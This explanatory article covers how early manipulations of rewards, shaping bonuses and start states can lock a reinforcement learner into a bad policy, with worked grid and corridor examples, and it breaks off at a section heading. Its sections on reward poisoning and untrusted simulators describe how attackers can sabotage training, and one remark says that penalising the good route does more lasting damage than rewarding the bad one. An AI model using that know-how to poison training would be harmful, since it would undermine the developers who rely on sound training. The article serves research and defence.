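# How manipulated starting states and early rewards can fix a reinforcement learner on a bad policy

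## What the first episodes of reinforcement learning decide, and who can alter them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by acting, receiving numerical rewards, and adjusting its behaviour to collect more of them. Engineers use it to train game players, robot controllers and large language models. Most machine learning programs learn from data that somebody else assembled, such as a collection of photographs, but a reinforcement learner generates its own data by acting. What it has learned so far determines how it acts, so its earliest experience affects which experience it collects later.

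Someone who controls the first part of training, for instance by choosing where the learner starts or temporarily adding a bonus to its rewards, may be able to steer it towards a bad policy that it keeps following after the interference ends. A designer can do the same by accident. Some learners recover soon afterwards, others take very long, and some stay stuck.

### States, rewards and action values

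The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. At each step, the learner is in some state, such as a square on a board or a set of joint angles. It takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Many tasks are divided into episodes. The start-state distribution gives the probability that an episode begins in each state, and the episode ends when the learner reaches a terminal state or a time limit.

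The learner tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ to the power k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1.0 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Discounting favours short routes, and a small reward close to the start can be worth as much as a much larger one far away.

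A policy is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state. An action value, or Q-value, is the learner's estimate of the total future reward after taking a given action in a given state. If the action values were correct, the best policy would simply take the highest-valued action everywhere. Q-learning, the usual introductory algorithm, begins with arbitrary values and corrects one of them after every step:

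Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a is the action just taken, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the error, which is the new estimate of the action's value minus the old estimate in the table. The learning rate α sets how much of that error the learner corrects in each update.

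*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching tool that runs this algorithm on a five-by-five grid. The learner starts in the top left corner. Reaching the goal in the bottom right corner gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Entering either of two pits gives a penalty of 10 and also ends the episode. Two cells are walls, and every other step gives a penalty of 0.1. The shortest route to the goal takes eight steps. By default, α is 0.3 and γ is 0.95.

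Suppose every value starts at zero and the learner happens to reach the goal along the bottom row in its first episode. The second-to-last move earns −0.1 and leads to a cell whose values are all zero, so its new value is 0.3 × (−0.1) = −0.03. The last move earns 10 and ends the episode, so its value becomes 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. When the learner next makes that second-to-last move, the update gives −0.03 + 0.3 × (−0.1 + 0.95 × 3.0 + 0.03) = 0.804. The effect of the goal's reward spreads back about one cell per visit, so it takes repeated visits before the values at the start favour heading for the goal.

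### Exploration, and the loop between policy and data

A learner that always took its top-rated action would never discover that a low rating was wrong. The common remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the learner takes its top-rated action with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. The exploration schedule sets how often the learner tries actions it does not currently rate best, and how that changes over training. Murphy points out that a constant ε is wasteful, because the learner keeps sampling actions its data have already shown to be bad, and that lowering ε to zero over time removes the waste. But once ε is near zero, the learner rarely retries low-rated actions, so a wrong low rating is unlikely to be corrected.

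Exploration rules differ in how they react to a distorted rating. Boltzmann exploration picks each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its rating. Murphy compares it with ε-greedy exploration on a choice between two actions. With ratings of 4.90 and 5.10, the Boltzmann rule (at a temperature of 1) picks the lower-rated action 45 per cent of the time; with ratings of 1.00 and 9.00, it does so about once in 3,000 tries. An ε-greedy learner with ε at 0.1 picks it 5 per cent of the time in both cases. An early bonus that inflates one rating therefore leaves the alternatives with few trials under the Boltzmann rule, while the ε-greedy learner keeps trying them at the same rate, at least in that one state.

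The policy chooses actions, which determine the states the learner visits. Those visits supply the data for updating the learner's values, and the updated values determine the next policy. In deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network replaces the table, *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (2025) notes that the untrained network determines the initial distribution of data. Visits can remain uneven even after long training. Jueng ran the grid for 50,000 episodes with its ordinary rewards and ε at 0.3, and the learned policy still chose a wrong action in about 1.5 per cent of cells, all of them far from the start, where the learner seldom went.

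Many deep learners also keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they repeatedly train on. The deep Q-network (DQN), a neural version of Q-learning, builds its training batches from randomly chosen past experiences, as *Random Projection in Neural Episodic Control* (2019) describes. If someone alters the early rewards, the altered rewards stay in the buffer, and the learner keeps training on them after the alteration stops, until newer experience displaces them.

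### What an early manipulation can touch

An early manipulation is a change to starting states, layout or rewards that lasts only for the first part of training. Starting states determine which parts of the task the learner sees. The layout and the rules for ending an episode determine what it can reach from there. Rewards directly change its estimates of how good each state or action is. The reward change may be a shaping reward, which a designer adds to the task's own reward to guide learning. One form, potential-based shaping, leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

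Honest designers routinely adjust all of these. In *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) measured how much such adjustments matter in three simulated robot tasks. They trained a controller with every design aid and others with one aid removed, then scored all of them in an environment without any aids.

| Task | All aids kept | Single starting state | No early termination | Sparse reward |
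|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllegroHand (robot hand holding an object) | 38,777 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Humanoid | 7,554 | 5,735 | 705 | 5,237 |
| Anymal (four-legged robot) | −45 | −17 | −43 | −2,789 |

With a single starting state, the robot hand scored nothing, while the four-legged robot, Anymal, did slightly better than before. The same kind of change can therefore ruin performance on one task and improve it on another, which leaves designers without a general rule. Park and colleagues write that early termination improves training in all three tasks, though their Anymal score barely changes without it. All these changes lasted throughout training, so the results show how strongly starting states, termination rules and rewards affect the outcome, but not whether any harm would persist after the change ended. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, had already found strong effects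 of starting states, rewards and termination rules in simulated walking. In 2025, *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* still described the design of training environments as underexplored.

### Who is in a position to do it

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that many simulators, including the widely used MuJoCo and PyBullet, take in an action and return the next state, while the customer's own code computes the reward. A malicious company that supplies such a simulator can change what the learner observes and how the simulated world responds to its actions, but cannot see or set the rewards. If the simulator also resets the world between episodes, the supplier controls the starting states too. Earlier work on planting hidden behaviours assumed attackers with far more access, who could read and rewrite rewards. Some could also edit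 the replay buffer after seeing how things turned out, which often requires malware with access to the training machine's memory. A supplier has to decide on each change while the episode is still running.

In language model training, the supplier of the environment often provides the reward as well. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at firms that build training environments and laboratories that use them. Outside firms sell environments together with graders, the programs that score the model's attempts, under contracts that often run to six or seven figures per quarter. Nobody Barber and Denain quote describes sabotage, but one laboratory researcher complained of website clones so full of bugs that they were useless for training. Honest but careless suppliers therefore have the same access that a saboteur would use.

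Someone with access to the reward channel can deliberately alter the rewards a learner receives during training, which is called reward poisoning. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, model an attacker who sees every state, action and reward and passes the learner a substitute reward. They add up the sizes of all the alterations over T episodes, and call a task attackable if that total can grow more slowly than T while the learner still follows the attacker's chosen policy in nearly every episode. For a class of tasks with a linear structure, they prove an exact test of whether a task is attackable. In some of these tasks, an attacker with full control of the rewards can succeed only if the total alteration grows in proportion to T, even against a standard learner with no defences.

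Their attack has to continue throughout training, so it is not an early manipulation. The attacker leaves the reward alone whenever the learner follows the target policy and alters it when the learner strays. The alterations become rare, but the attacker must still alter the reward for any later exploration. The attack that Rathbun and colleagues designed also runs throughout training. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists other forms of poisoning, such as tampering with the learner's actions before they take effect. Success against a learner that is still under attack is little evidence of how the same learner will behave a thousand episodes after the attacker has gone.

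Designers can make mistakes at any stage of training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A technical error exposed about 8 per cent of the Mythos model's chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) to the reward function, and the same error had already affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing. A separate error affected far fewer episodes, concentrated near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Neither fits the definition of an early manipulation, but the late error is a useful contrast because a mistake near the end leaves little training in which to undo it, so even a learner capable of recovering may go into use with the damage.

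Other design faults concern the exploration schedule. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021), a catalogue of developers' errors, includes programs that never explore and programs with a badly chosen ε or decay rate. These faults are harmful on their own and worse after a misleading start, because the learner needs exploration to discover that its early experience was misleading.

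### Entrenchment and the test for it

Entrenchment means that a learner's policy remains worse than an unmanipulated learner's after the manipulation that caused the gap has stopped. To test for it, researchers can train one learner under the manipulation for some number of episodes, then withdraw the manipulation and keep training. They train a second learner on the clean task throughout, with the same algorithm and settings. They then compare the two on the task's own reward, using enough random seeds for each that any difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

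Suppose the manipulation covers the first 200 of 1,000 episodes. The manipulated learner then has only 800 episodes of unmanipulated training, and it may trail a clean learner at episode 1,000 for that reason alone. Comparing it with a clean learner trained for 800 episodes is a fairer test of lasting harm. If the two perform equally well, the manipulation only wasted 200 episodes. If the manipulated learner performs worse, the early episodes did damage that 800 unmanipulated episodes have not repaired.

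A manipulated learner may catch up with an unmanipulated one late or never. These two cases differ in regret, the reward lost by not having chosen the best action throughout. In a permanent failure, the manipulated learner loses reward in every episode and its regret grows for as long as training lasts, whereas in a slow recovery the extra regret eventually levels off. An experiment that ends before the learner catches up can't show which case applies, so telling them apart requires an argument about the algorithm. The distinction may not matter much to someone with a fixed training budget, since a recovery that needs ten times that budget will never happen.

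### Three failures that look alike

A learner may repeat a bad action for several reasons, and the behavior alone does not show which one applies. The policy may be optimal for the reward the learner actually receives, in which case learning worked and the reward is at fault. Or, as *The many faces of optimism* (2008) describes, the learner may have explored too little and become stuck with a suboptimal policy, without discovering that a better one exists under the same reward. If the learner uses a neural network, it may also have collected the data it needs, but the network cannot learn from them. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, draws attention to this step, in which a deep learner must compress its collected experience into a model. The step can fail through primacy bias, which is overfitting to early experience that damages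 later learning.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the reward is faulty, it needs correcting, after which a learner that still explores can adapt. If the learner never tried the better path, it must explore further, because correcting the reward does not supply the missing experience. If the network can no longer learn, more data will not help much. A sign of this problem is that a new network trained on the same stored experience does better than the old one.

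Jueng's grid shows how easily one cause of a bad policy can be mistaken for another. When Jueng changed the pit reward from −10 to +5, the learner ended up heading for a pit in 10 of 10 random seeds, and 100 per cent of training episodes ended in one. This policy was suboptimal even under the changed reward. The grid is small enough to calculate the best policy exactly, and that policy still goes to the goal. Reaching a pit four steps from the start gives three rewards of −0.1 and then one of 5, for a discounted total of about 4.0, while the eight-step route to the goal gives 6.38. Jueng at first mistook the result for reward hacking, in which a learner maximises the reward as written in a way its designer did not intend.

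The trap works because the pit is close and entering it ends the episode, so the learner hardly ever gets far enough to find the goal. If the 100 per cent is exact, the goal's reward never entered the table. Once the ratings in every cell point towards the nearer pit, any route to the goal needs at least four random moves in the right direction. With ε at 0.3 and four possible moves, each has a probability of 0.075. Adding up the eight shortest routes gives something like one chance in ten thousand per episode, and Jueng's runs lasted 600 episodes. Yet with the ordinary rewards, the same ε was enough to solve the grid. Because ε stayed constant, the chance never fell to zero, and a long enough run would have reached the goal repeatedly, so in principle the learner was recovering very slowly. If ε had decayed to zero, the failure could have become permanent.

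Jueng then set the pit reward to +20. This made the four-step route worth 16.86, more than the goal, so the best policy was to head for a pit. The learner again did so in all 10 seeds. Its behaviour was the same as before, but this time it had correctly solved the problem it was given, and the error was in the problem. The two routes are worth the same at a pit reward of 7.774, and above that the best policy switches to the pit.

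This kind of exact calculation needs a complete model of the task, which is rarely available for large tasks. A partial check is to compare the learner's policy with other policies, including ones written by hand, under the reward the learner receives. If another policy earns more, the learner's policy is not optimal for that reward, and something else must explain why the learner settled on it.

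Jueng kept the edited pit reward in place throughout each run, so the experiment separates two causes of a bad policy but doesn't test for entrenchment. Part of that missing test can be calculated. If the table values the final move into the pit at +5 and the pit reward returns to −10, the next visit lowers that value to 5 + 0.3 × (−10 − 5) = 0.5, and the visit after that lowers it to −2.65. The learner would quickly find out that the pit is bad because it keeps going there. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the goal, which the learner has no habit of visiting.

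## Analysis of shaping rewards that are added early and then withdrawn

When Jueng gave the learner +5 for entering a pit, the learner missed a better goal. Designers also add rewards for good reasons, usually because the task's own reward comes so rarely that the learner has nothing to learn from. They often plan to remove the added reward once the learner is competent, but by then it has shaped both the learner's action values and its record of what it has tried. If the learner keeps its values in a table, we can work out by hand most of what happens next.

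### Bonuses that change the best policy

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a learner to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The learner rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

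Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a simplified version. The bicycle moves along a short line of positions leading to the goal. Every step has a reward of −1, a step toward the goal adds a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal adds 100. A step forward therefore yields 2 and a step back yields −1, so each round trip yields 1. Without discounting, enough round trips yield more than reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every step back, each round trip yields −2, so going back and forth no longer increases the total reward.

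### Potential-based shaping and its guarantee

Potential-based shaping applies this kind of refund everywhere. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that seem more promising. For a move from s to s′ the learner receives, on top of the task's reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Consider an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The second, discounted by one step, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, the next move cancels the term in Φ(s₂), and at the end of the episode the shaping rewards add up to

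γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states in between cancel, so the learner cannot gain extra reward by going around a loop. Φ(s₀) does not depend on what the learner does. If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, the other term goes to zero, and shaping changes the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that every policy that is optimal with such shaping is also optimal without it, and the reverse. The proof takes a few lines. The optimal action values Q* satisfy

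Q*(s, a) = average of [ r + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

where the average is over the possible next states. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets. The result is the same equation with r + F in place of r and Q* − Φ in place of Q*. The optimal values of the shaped task are therefore Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action in a state loses the same amount, so their ranking does not change. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for the values of any policy, which means that a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

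Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the task.

Shaping needs an extra condition when episodes end, because the learner's actions influence where they end and so affect the term γ^N Φ(s_N). *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, a learner that starts from a state of zero potential receives 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. If γ is above 10/99 (about 0.1), it prefers the first, which has no real reward. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, even if only a time limit stopped it, fixes this. Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the shaping reward on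 the last step, but that moves the problem to the states just before the end.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

The theorem describes which policies are optimal, but not how a learner reaches one. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learners that go through identical experiences. The first starts with values Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward. The second starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping. If both tables have changed by the same amounts so far, the next update also changes them equally. The shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first learner's error. The second learner's error contains the same two terms because its values for the next and current states are higher than the first learner's by Φ(s′) and Φ(s), respectively. The tables' entries therefore always differ by exactly Φ(s).

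That difference is the same for all actions in a state, so both learners behave identically under any exploration rule that depends only on the differences between action values, such as ε-greedy or Boltzmann exploration.

A potential-based bonus that runs throughout training thus has the same effect as a set of initial value estimates. Q-learning converges to the optimal values from any initial values if the learning rate falls in the right way and the learner keeps trying every action. But the initial values determine what the learner tries first. Wiewiora points out that in tasks where the learner must find a goal, reaching it even once may take time exponential in the number of states and actions if the initial values are too low. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time is only polynomial. Trying an action that is rated too high lowers its estimated value,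 so the learner moves on to another. If every action is rated too low, the first mediocre one the learner tries can look better than all the rest.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows the size of this effect in an experiment. A learner had to cross a 25-by-25 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, with no reward except at the goal. The potential was the exact optimal value of each state, which is about the best guidance a potential can give, though a designer would not normally have it. Under this shaping, an optimal action is worth exactly zero and every other action is worth less than zero.

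When the action values all started at 1 or all started at −1, the learner had not converged after 100,000 training steps. When they started at 0, it converged quickly, but its performance took much longer to settle because untried actions looked as good as the optimal ones it had found. The best initial value was one Müller and Kudenko describe as slightly pessimistic about the optimal actions. They print it as 0.01, but their argument only works if it is just below zero, so a minus sign is probably missing.

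The first update explains why. If every entry starts at Q_init, trying an action raises its entry when the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q_init and lowers it otherwise. When Q_init is 1, trying even an optimal action lowers its entry, so the learner has to try everything, possibly many times. When Q_init is −1, trying a wrong action can raise its entry, so the learner repeats whichever one it happened to try early.

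Müller and Kudenko correct for this by adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state, which moves the shaped rewards to the right side of the threshold. Because terminal states must keep a potential of zero, this correction can also make all endings, including the goal, more or less attractive. Smooth potentials can also penalize small steps in the right direction. With γ at 0.99 and a potential of 50, a move that raises the potential by less than about 0.5 earns a negative shaping reward.

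### What withdrawal does to the learned values

Wiewiora's equivalence applies to a fixed potential, but withdrawing the shaping changes the potential. The effect can be derived for a tabular learner under three assumptions. The potential is zero at terminal states, shaping lasts long enough for the table to reach the shaped optimum, Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), and the designer then removes the shaping all at once without changing the table.

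The next time the learner takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, the update aims at r + γ max [Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)]. If a always leads to s′, this equals

Q*(s, a) − γΦ(s′)

The entry in the table is Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), so the error is Φ(s) − γΦ(s′), which is −F. Each entry therefore starts to change by the negative of the shaping reward that its action used to earn. Actions that lead to high-potential states lose the most, and these are the right actions if the potential was good advice. Wiewiora's equivalence implies that the learner now behaves like one that has perfect values and has just begun to receive the same shaping reward with its sign reversed.

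While the next state's learned values stay unchanged, withdrawing the shaping reward can push the best action's learned value below its rival's only if that reward exceeded the action's true advantage. Suppose the best action is truly worth 4.5 and its rival 3.5, γ is 0.9, and the potential is 2 in the current state and 4 in the state the best action leads to. The table then holds 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 for the best action and 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 for the rival. After withdrawal, the best action's target is 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, its value falls below 1.5 on the tenth visit, and the learner switches to the rival. If the rival's value then stays the same or rises, a purely greedy learner never goes back.

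The values of the next state do change, however, and the correction starts at the end of the episode. The final step into the goal has no next state, so its target is correct as soon as the shaping stops, and correct values then spread backwards from there. If the best action in the example leads to a state one step from a goal worth 5, the action's value dips to about 2.14 and then recovers, staying above the rival's 1.5 throughout. States far from the goal are at greater risk because the correction takes longer to reach them.

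A tabular learner can avoid the disturbance by adding Φ(s) to every entry when shaping is withdrawn. By Wiewiora's proof, the result is exactly the table of a learner that started with Q₀ + Φ and never received shaping. This works at any point in training, even long before the values have converged.

### Overestimates, underestimates and the two routes

Some early rewards distort the value estimate of one action more than another, and the direction of the distortion then matters a great deal. Consider a task with one choice per episode, where route A is worth 0.5 and route B is worth 1.0. The learning rate is 0.1, so each visit to a route removes a tenth of the error in its estimate.

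Suppose an early bonus has raised the estimate for A to 1.5, while the estimate for B is 0.8. After the bonus stops, a greedy learner keeps choosing A, and its estimate for A after n visits is 0.5 + 0.9ⁿ. This is 0.814 after 11 visits and 0.782 after 12, which is below the estimate for B. The learner then switches to B, its estimate for B rises, and it stays there. Over the 12 visits to A, it forgoes 6 units of reward.

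Suppose that an early penalty has pushed the estimate for B down to 0, while the estimate for A is correct at 0.5. A greedy learner always chooses A and loses 0.5 in every episode. Because its estimate of A is already accurate, further experience never leads it to try B. An ε-greedy learner with ε at 0.1 still tries B in about one episode out of twenty. After seven visits, its estimate for B is 1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52, which is higher than its estimate for A. Those seven visits take about 140 episodes, over which the learner loses roughly 66 units of reward. If ε starts at 0.1 but shrinks by 1 per cent per episode, the learner makes only five random visits to B on average in the whole of training, and most likely never switches.

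| After the manipulation stops | Estimate for A (worth 0.5) | Estimate for B (worth 1.0) | Switch to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus on A, greedy learner | 1.5 | 0.8 | after 12 episodes |
| Penalty on B, greedy learner | 0.5 | 0 | never |
| Penalty on B, ε fixed at 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | after about 140 episodes |

The learner gradually corrects an overestimate by acting on it. Underestimates last longer because they keep the learner away from the experience that would correct them. An attacker who wants reward poisoning to do lasting damage would therefore do better to penalise the good route than to reward the bad one.

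Still, correcting an overestimate is not always enough for recovery. In the first case, the learner returned to B because it already rated B at 0.8, above the true value of A. Had the bonus kept it on A from the first episode, B might still have its initial value of 0, and the estimate for A would settle at 0.5 and remain higher. The same holds for Grześ's two endings. With γ at 0.99 and both endings learned under the faulty potential, the worthless ending starts at 990 and the good one at 109.9, and the worthless one falls below the good one after 21 visits. If the learner has never tried the good ending and still rates it at 0, the value of the worthless one falls towards 0 but never below it.

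The asymmetry also affects the choice of potential, because removing a positive potential leaves values too low, while removing a negative one leaves them too high. In the grid experiments of Ng and colleagues, as Klassen presents them, the potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Withdrawing it from a fully trained table would make every action look too good, so the learner would test its options and find the errors. A positive potential that gives the same advice would leave the learner pessimistic.

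### An easy goal in front of a better one

*Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2023) includes a maze with the same rewards as the two routes. The easier goal to reach gives a reward of 0.5, the harder one gives 1, and reaching either ends the episode. With γ at 0.99, the better goal is still worth more even if it is 68 steps further away. As with Jueng's pit, a learner that settles on the easy goal seldom reaches the other.

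Potential-based shaping with zero potential at both goals can affect which goal the learner finds first, but it cannot make the easy one optimal. A plain bonus of 1 for reaching the easy goal makes that goal optimal while the bonus lasts. Once the bonus ends, the learner learns within a few dozen visits that the easy goal's reward is only 0.5. Whether it then stops pursuing that goal depends on its value estimate for the harder one, which it may never have reached if the bonus came early.

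Mguni and colleagues used the maze to test a second learning program that decides where to add shaping rewards. The program learned to place them along the path to the better goal. Partway through training, the learner began reaching the easy goal less often and the better one more often. This shows that a preference for an easy goal need not be permanent if something draws the learner past it, though the experiment did not involve withdrawing a bonus.

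### Fading a bonus out

In practice, designers often reduce a shaping reward gradually. *PhysEDA* (2026), a system for chip design, multiplies a potential-based shaping term by a weight that falls from 1 to 0 along a cosine curve over 200 epochs. Its documentation warns that too strong a shaping signal early on can dominate the real reward and steer the policy towards states that have high potential but do not score well in the simulator.

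*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains a gap in this common recipe's guarantee. If the weight is w before a move and w′ after it, the terms cancel only when the shaping reward is γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s). Multiplying all of F by w instead leaves a remainder of γ(w − w′)Φ(s′) at every step, which is a small reward for being in high-potential states while the weight is falling. If the weight changes only between episodes, the remainder disappears because the weight is constant within each episode, but the table still holds values learned under the old weight. Fading therefore replaces the single large disturbance of a sudden withdrawal with many small ones, and a learner that adapts quickly enough can adjust to each before the next.

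*Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) proves that once a different, non-potential bonus has decayed to zero, the reward is the true one again. It adds that this does not undo earlier updates or recover the parameters of a learner trained without the bonus. The policy may therefore still reflect the bonus even though training ended on the true reward.

Other methods tie the fading to experience or keep the advice out of the learned values. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022), the bonus for an action shrinks with the square root of the number of times the learner has tried it. When the shaping was deliberately misleading, the learner reached the goal if the bonus decayed but could get stuck at a bad point if it did not. Untried actions keep their full bonus, so the method avoids creating the untested underestimates that caused the problem in the two-route example.

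Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, keep two tables of values, one for the task's reward and one for the advice. The learner acts on a weighted sum of both, and the weight on the advice falls to zero. Misleading advice can then affect which actions the learner tries, but it never enters the values for the task. In their experiments, the learner converged to the optimal policy even after misleading advice. The weight follows a schedule fixed in advance, which *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues can waste training on bad advice and drop good advice too soon.

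Behboudian and colleagues also found an error in an earlier method that turned arbitrary advice into a potential and learned that potential during training. The method can change the optimal policy, although its inventors claimed it would not as long as the potential started at zero. After the shaping rewards cancel, the current potential of the chosen action remains, and by then it is no longer zero and differs between actions. The error went unnoticed because the original experiments used only good advice. Once Behboudian and colleagues corrected the method, good advice no longer made learning faster.

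### Whether the order of rewards matters

Two training runs can reach the same final reward function by different paths. Adamczyk, Rojas and Kulkarni (2026), in *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula*, treat adapting to a changing reward as requiring extra work, as changing a physical system quickly does. For a single adjustable reward parameter, the rate of extra work at each moment is the square of the parameter's speed of change multiplied by a friction term, which is large where the effects of a change persist for a long time. Covering the same path at half the speed takes twice as long and halves the total extra work, which falls to zero only in the limit of infinitely slow change.

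The route by which reward weights change matters as well as the speed. In a 7-by-7 grid with two reward weights, friction is highest where the weights are equal. A straight line from the old weights to the new ones runs through that region, and the path with the least total friction goes around it. Adamczyk and colleagues note that potential-based changes may produce no friction in this framework, because they leave the optimal policy's behavior unchanged. This is consistent with the withdrawal derivation, in which the optimal policy also stays the same and the trouble comes from outdated values in the table. Their approximation assumes slow changes and a learner that stays close to the current optimum, so it is little guide to an abrupt withdrawal or a learner that never recovers.

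Learners that adjust action probabilities directly are also constrained because the probabilities must add up to one. *Quantum reinforcement learning in dynamic environments* (2025) points out that if the reward moves from one set of action sequences to a completely different set, the learner will try the second set less often the more firmly it has adopted the first.

An early reward can also have a lasting effect in neural networks, and that effect can be helpful. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, trained simulated robots on tasks whose full reward included a penalty for large actions. Learners trained on the full reward from the start often got stuck avoiding the penalty and neglecting the task. Learners that first trained without the penalty and then switched to the full reward did substantially better. At the switch,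 the researchers tried resetting either the network weights or the replay buffer. Resetting the buffer made little difference, and they concluded that the benefit came from the weights learned in the first phase. Weights learned under a misleading early reward could presumably have a lasting harmful effect, though this experiment did not test that.

Earlier rewards can affect how fast a language model learns later. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) compares copies of a model whose earlier rewards either depended on their answers or did not. Copies whose rewards depended on their answers learned faster afterwards, while unrelated rewards did little harm. The paper's hypothesis is that a noisy grader falls in between, so training with it would speed up later learning less than training with an accurate one.

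## Analysis of starting states and environment layout

In the two-route example, the learner picked its route with the first move of each episode, so one exploratory move was enough to try the better route. When the better option is several steps away, the learner needs several unlikely moves in a row to reach it, and how many depends on where episodes start.

In a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, a goal to the left of cell 1 gives a reward of 0.5 and a goal to the right of cell 5 gives a reward of 1. Every episode starts in cell 1 and ends when the learner reaches either goal. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the right-hand goal is worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 from cell 1, so the learner should walk right. If it has instead learned to rate left above right in every cell, and it picks a random move with probability ε = 0.1, it steps right with probability 0.05, since half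 of its random moves go right. It then takes five steps right in a row from the start about once in 3.2 million episodes.

If some episodes start in cell 5 instead, the learner needs only one exploratory step to reach the better goal, which it takes in about one in 20 of those episodes. This makes the goal easier to find, but its value still has to spread back to cell 1. With starts only in cells 1 and 5, the bottleneck is cell 3. Whether it starts in cell 1 or cell 5, the learner needs three exploratory moves to try going right from cell 3, and the chance of this is about one in 8,000. Starting episodes in every cell raises the chance to about one in 20 for episodes that start in cell 3.

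### Visits, updates and the mismatch coefficient

The state-visitation distribution measures how much of its time a policy spends in each state, with later visits counting for less:

d(s) = (1 − γ) [ P(s₀ = s) + γ P(s₁ = s) + γ² P(s₂ = s) + … ]

Here P(s₂ = s) is the probability that the learner is in state s after two steps, and the factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to one. The start-state distribution determines the first term and influences all the others.

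This quantity matters most for policy gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities in the direction that raises the expected return. If the probabilities are the parameters, the gradient for action a in state s is d(s)Q(s, a)/(1 − γ). A state the learner rarely visits therefore gets tiny updates, even if a much better action is available there.

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, measure how well the training starts cover the states that matter. Their distribution mismatch coefficient is

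D = max over s of d*(s) / μ(s)

where d* is the visitation distribution of the optimal policy from the task's usual starts, and μ(s) is the probability that a training episode starts in s. In the corridor, the optimal policy has visitation values of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081, 0.073 and 0.066 in cells 1 to 5. If 96 per cent of training episodes start in cell 1 and 1 per cent in each of the others, the largest ratio is 0.09/0.01 = 9, in cell 2. Cutting the 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises D to 90. If every episode starts in cell 1, D is infinite.

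Agarwal and colleagues prove that a simple policy gradient method finds a policy within δ of the optimum once the number of updates exceeds

64γ × (number of states) × (number of actions) × D² / ((1 − γ)⁶ δ²)

The bound grows with the square of D, so raising D from 9 to 90 multiplies it by 100. For the five-cell corridor with D = 9 and δ = 0.1, the bound is more than four trillion updates, so it is not a forecast of training time. Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, tightened the bound by one factor of δ and one of 1 − γ, but it still depends on D². Xiao also notes that D is at most the number of states when training starts are uniform over the states.

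An infinite D means that the optimal policy visits some state in which training never starts. The bound then gives no guarantee, but the learner may still succeed, since it can reach that state from another one. Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound without D for another algorithm, the natural policy gradient. Their proof assumes the algorithm knows exactly how good each action is in every reachable state, which a learner with badly chosen starts does not know.

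### A chain on which the gradient vanishes

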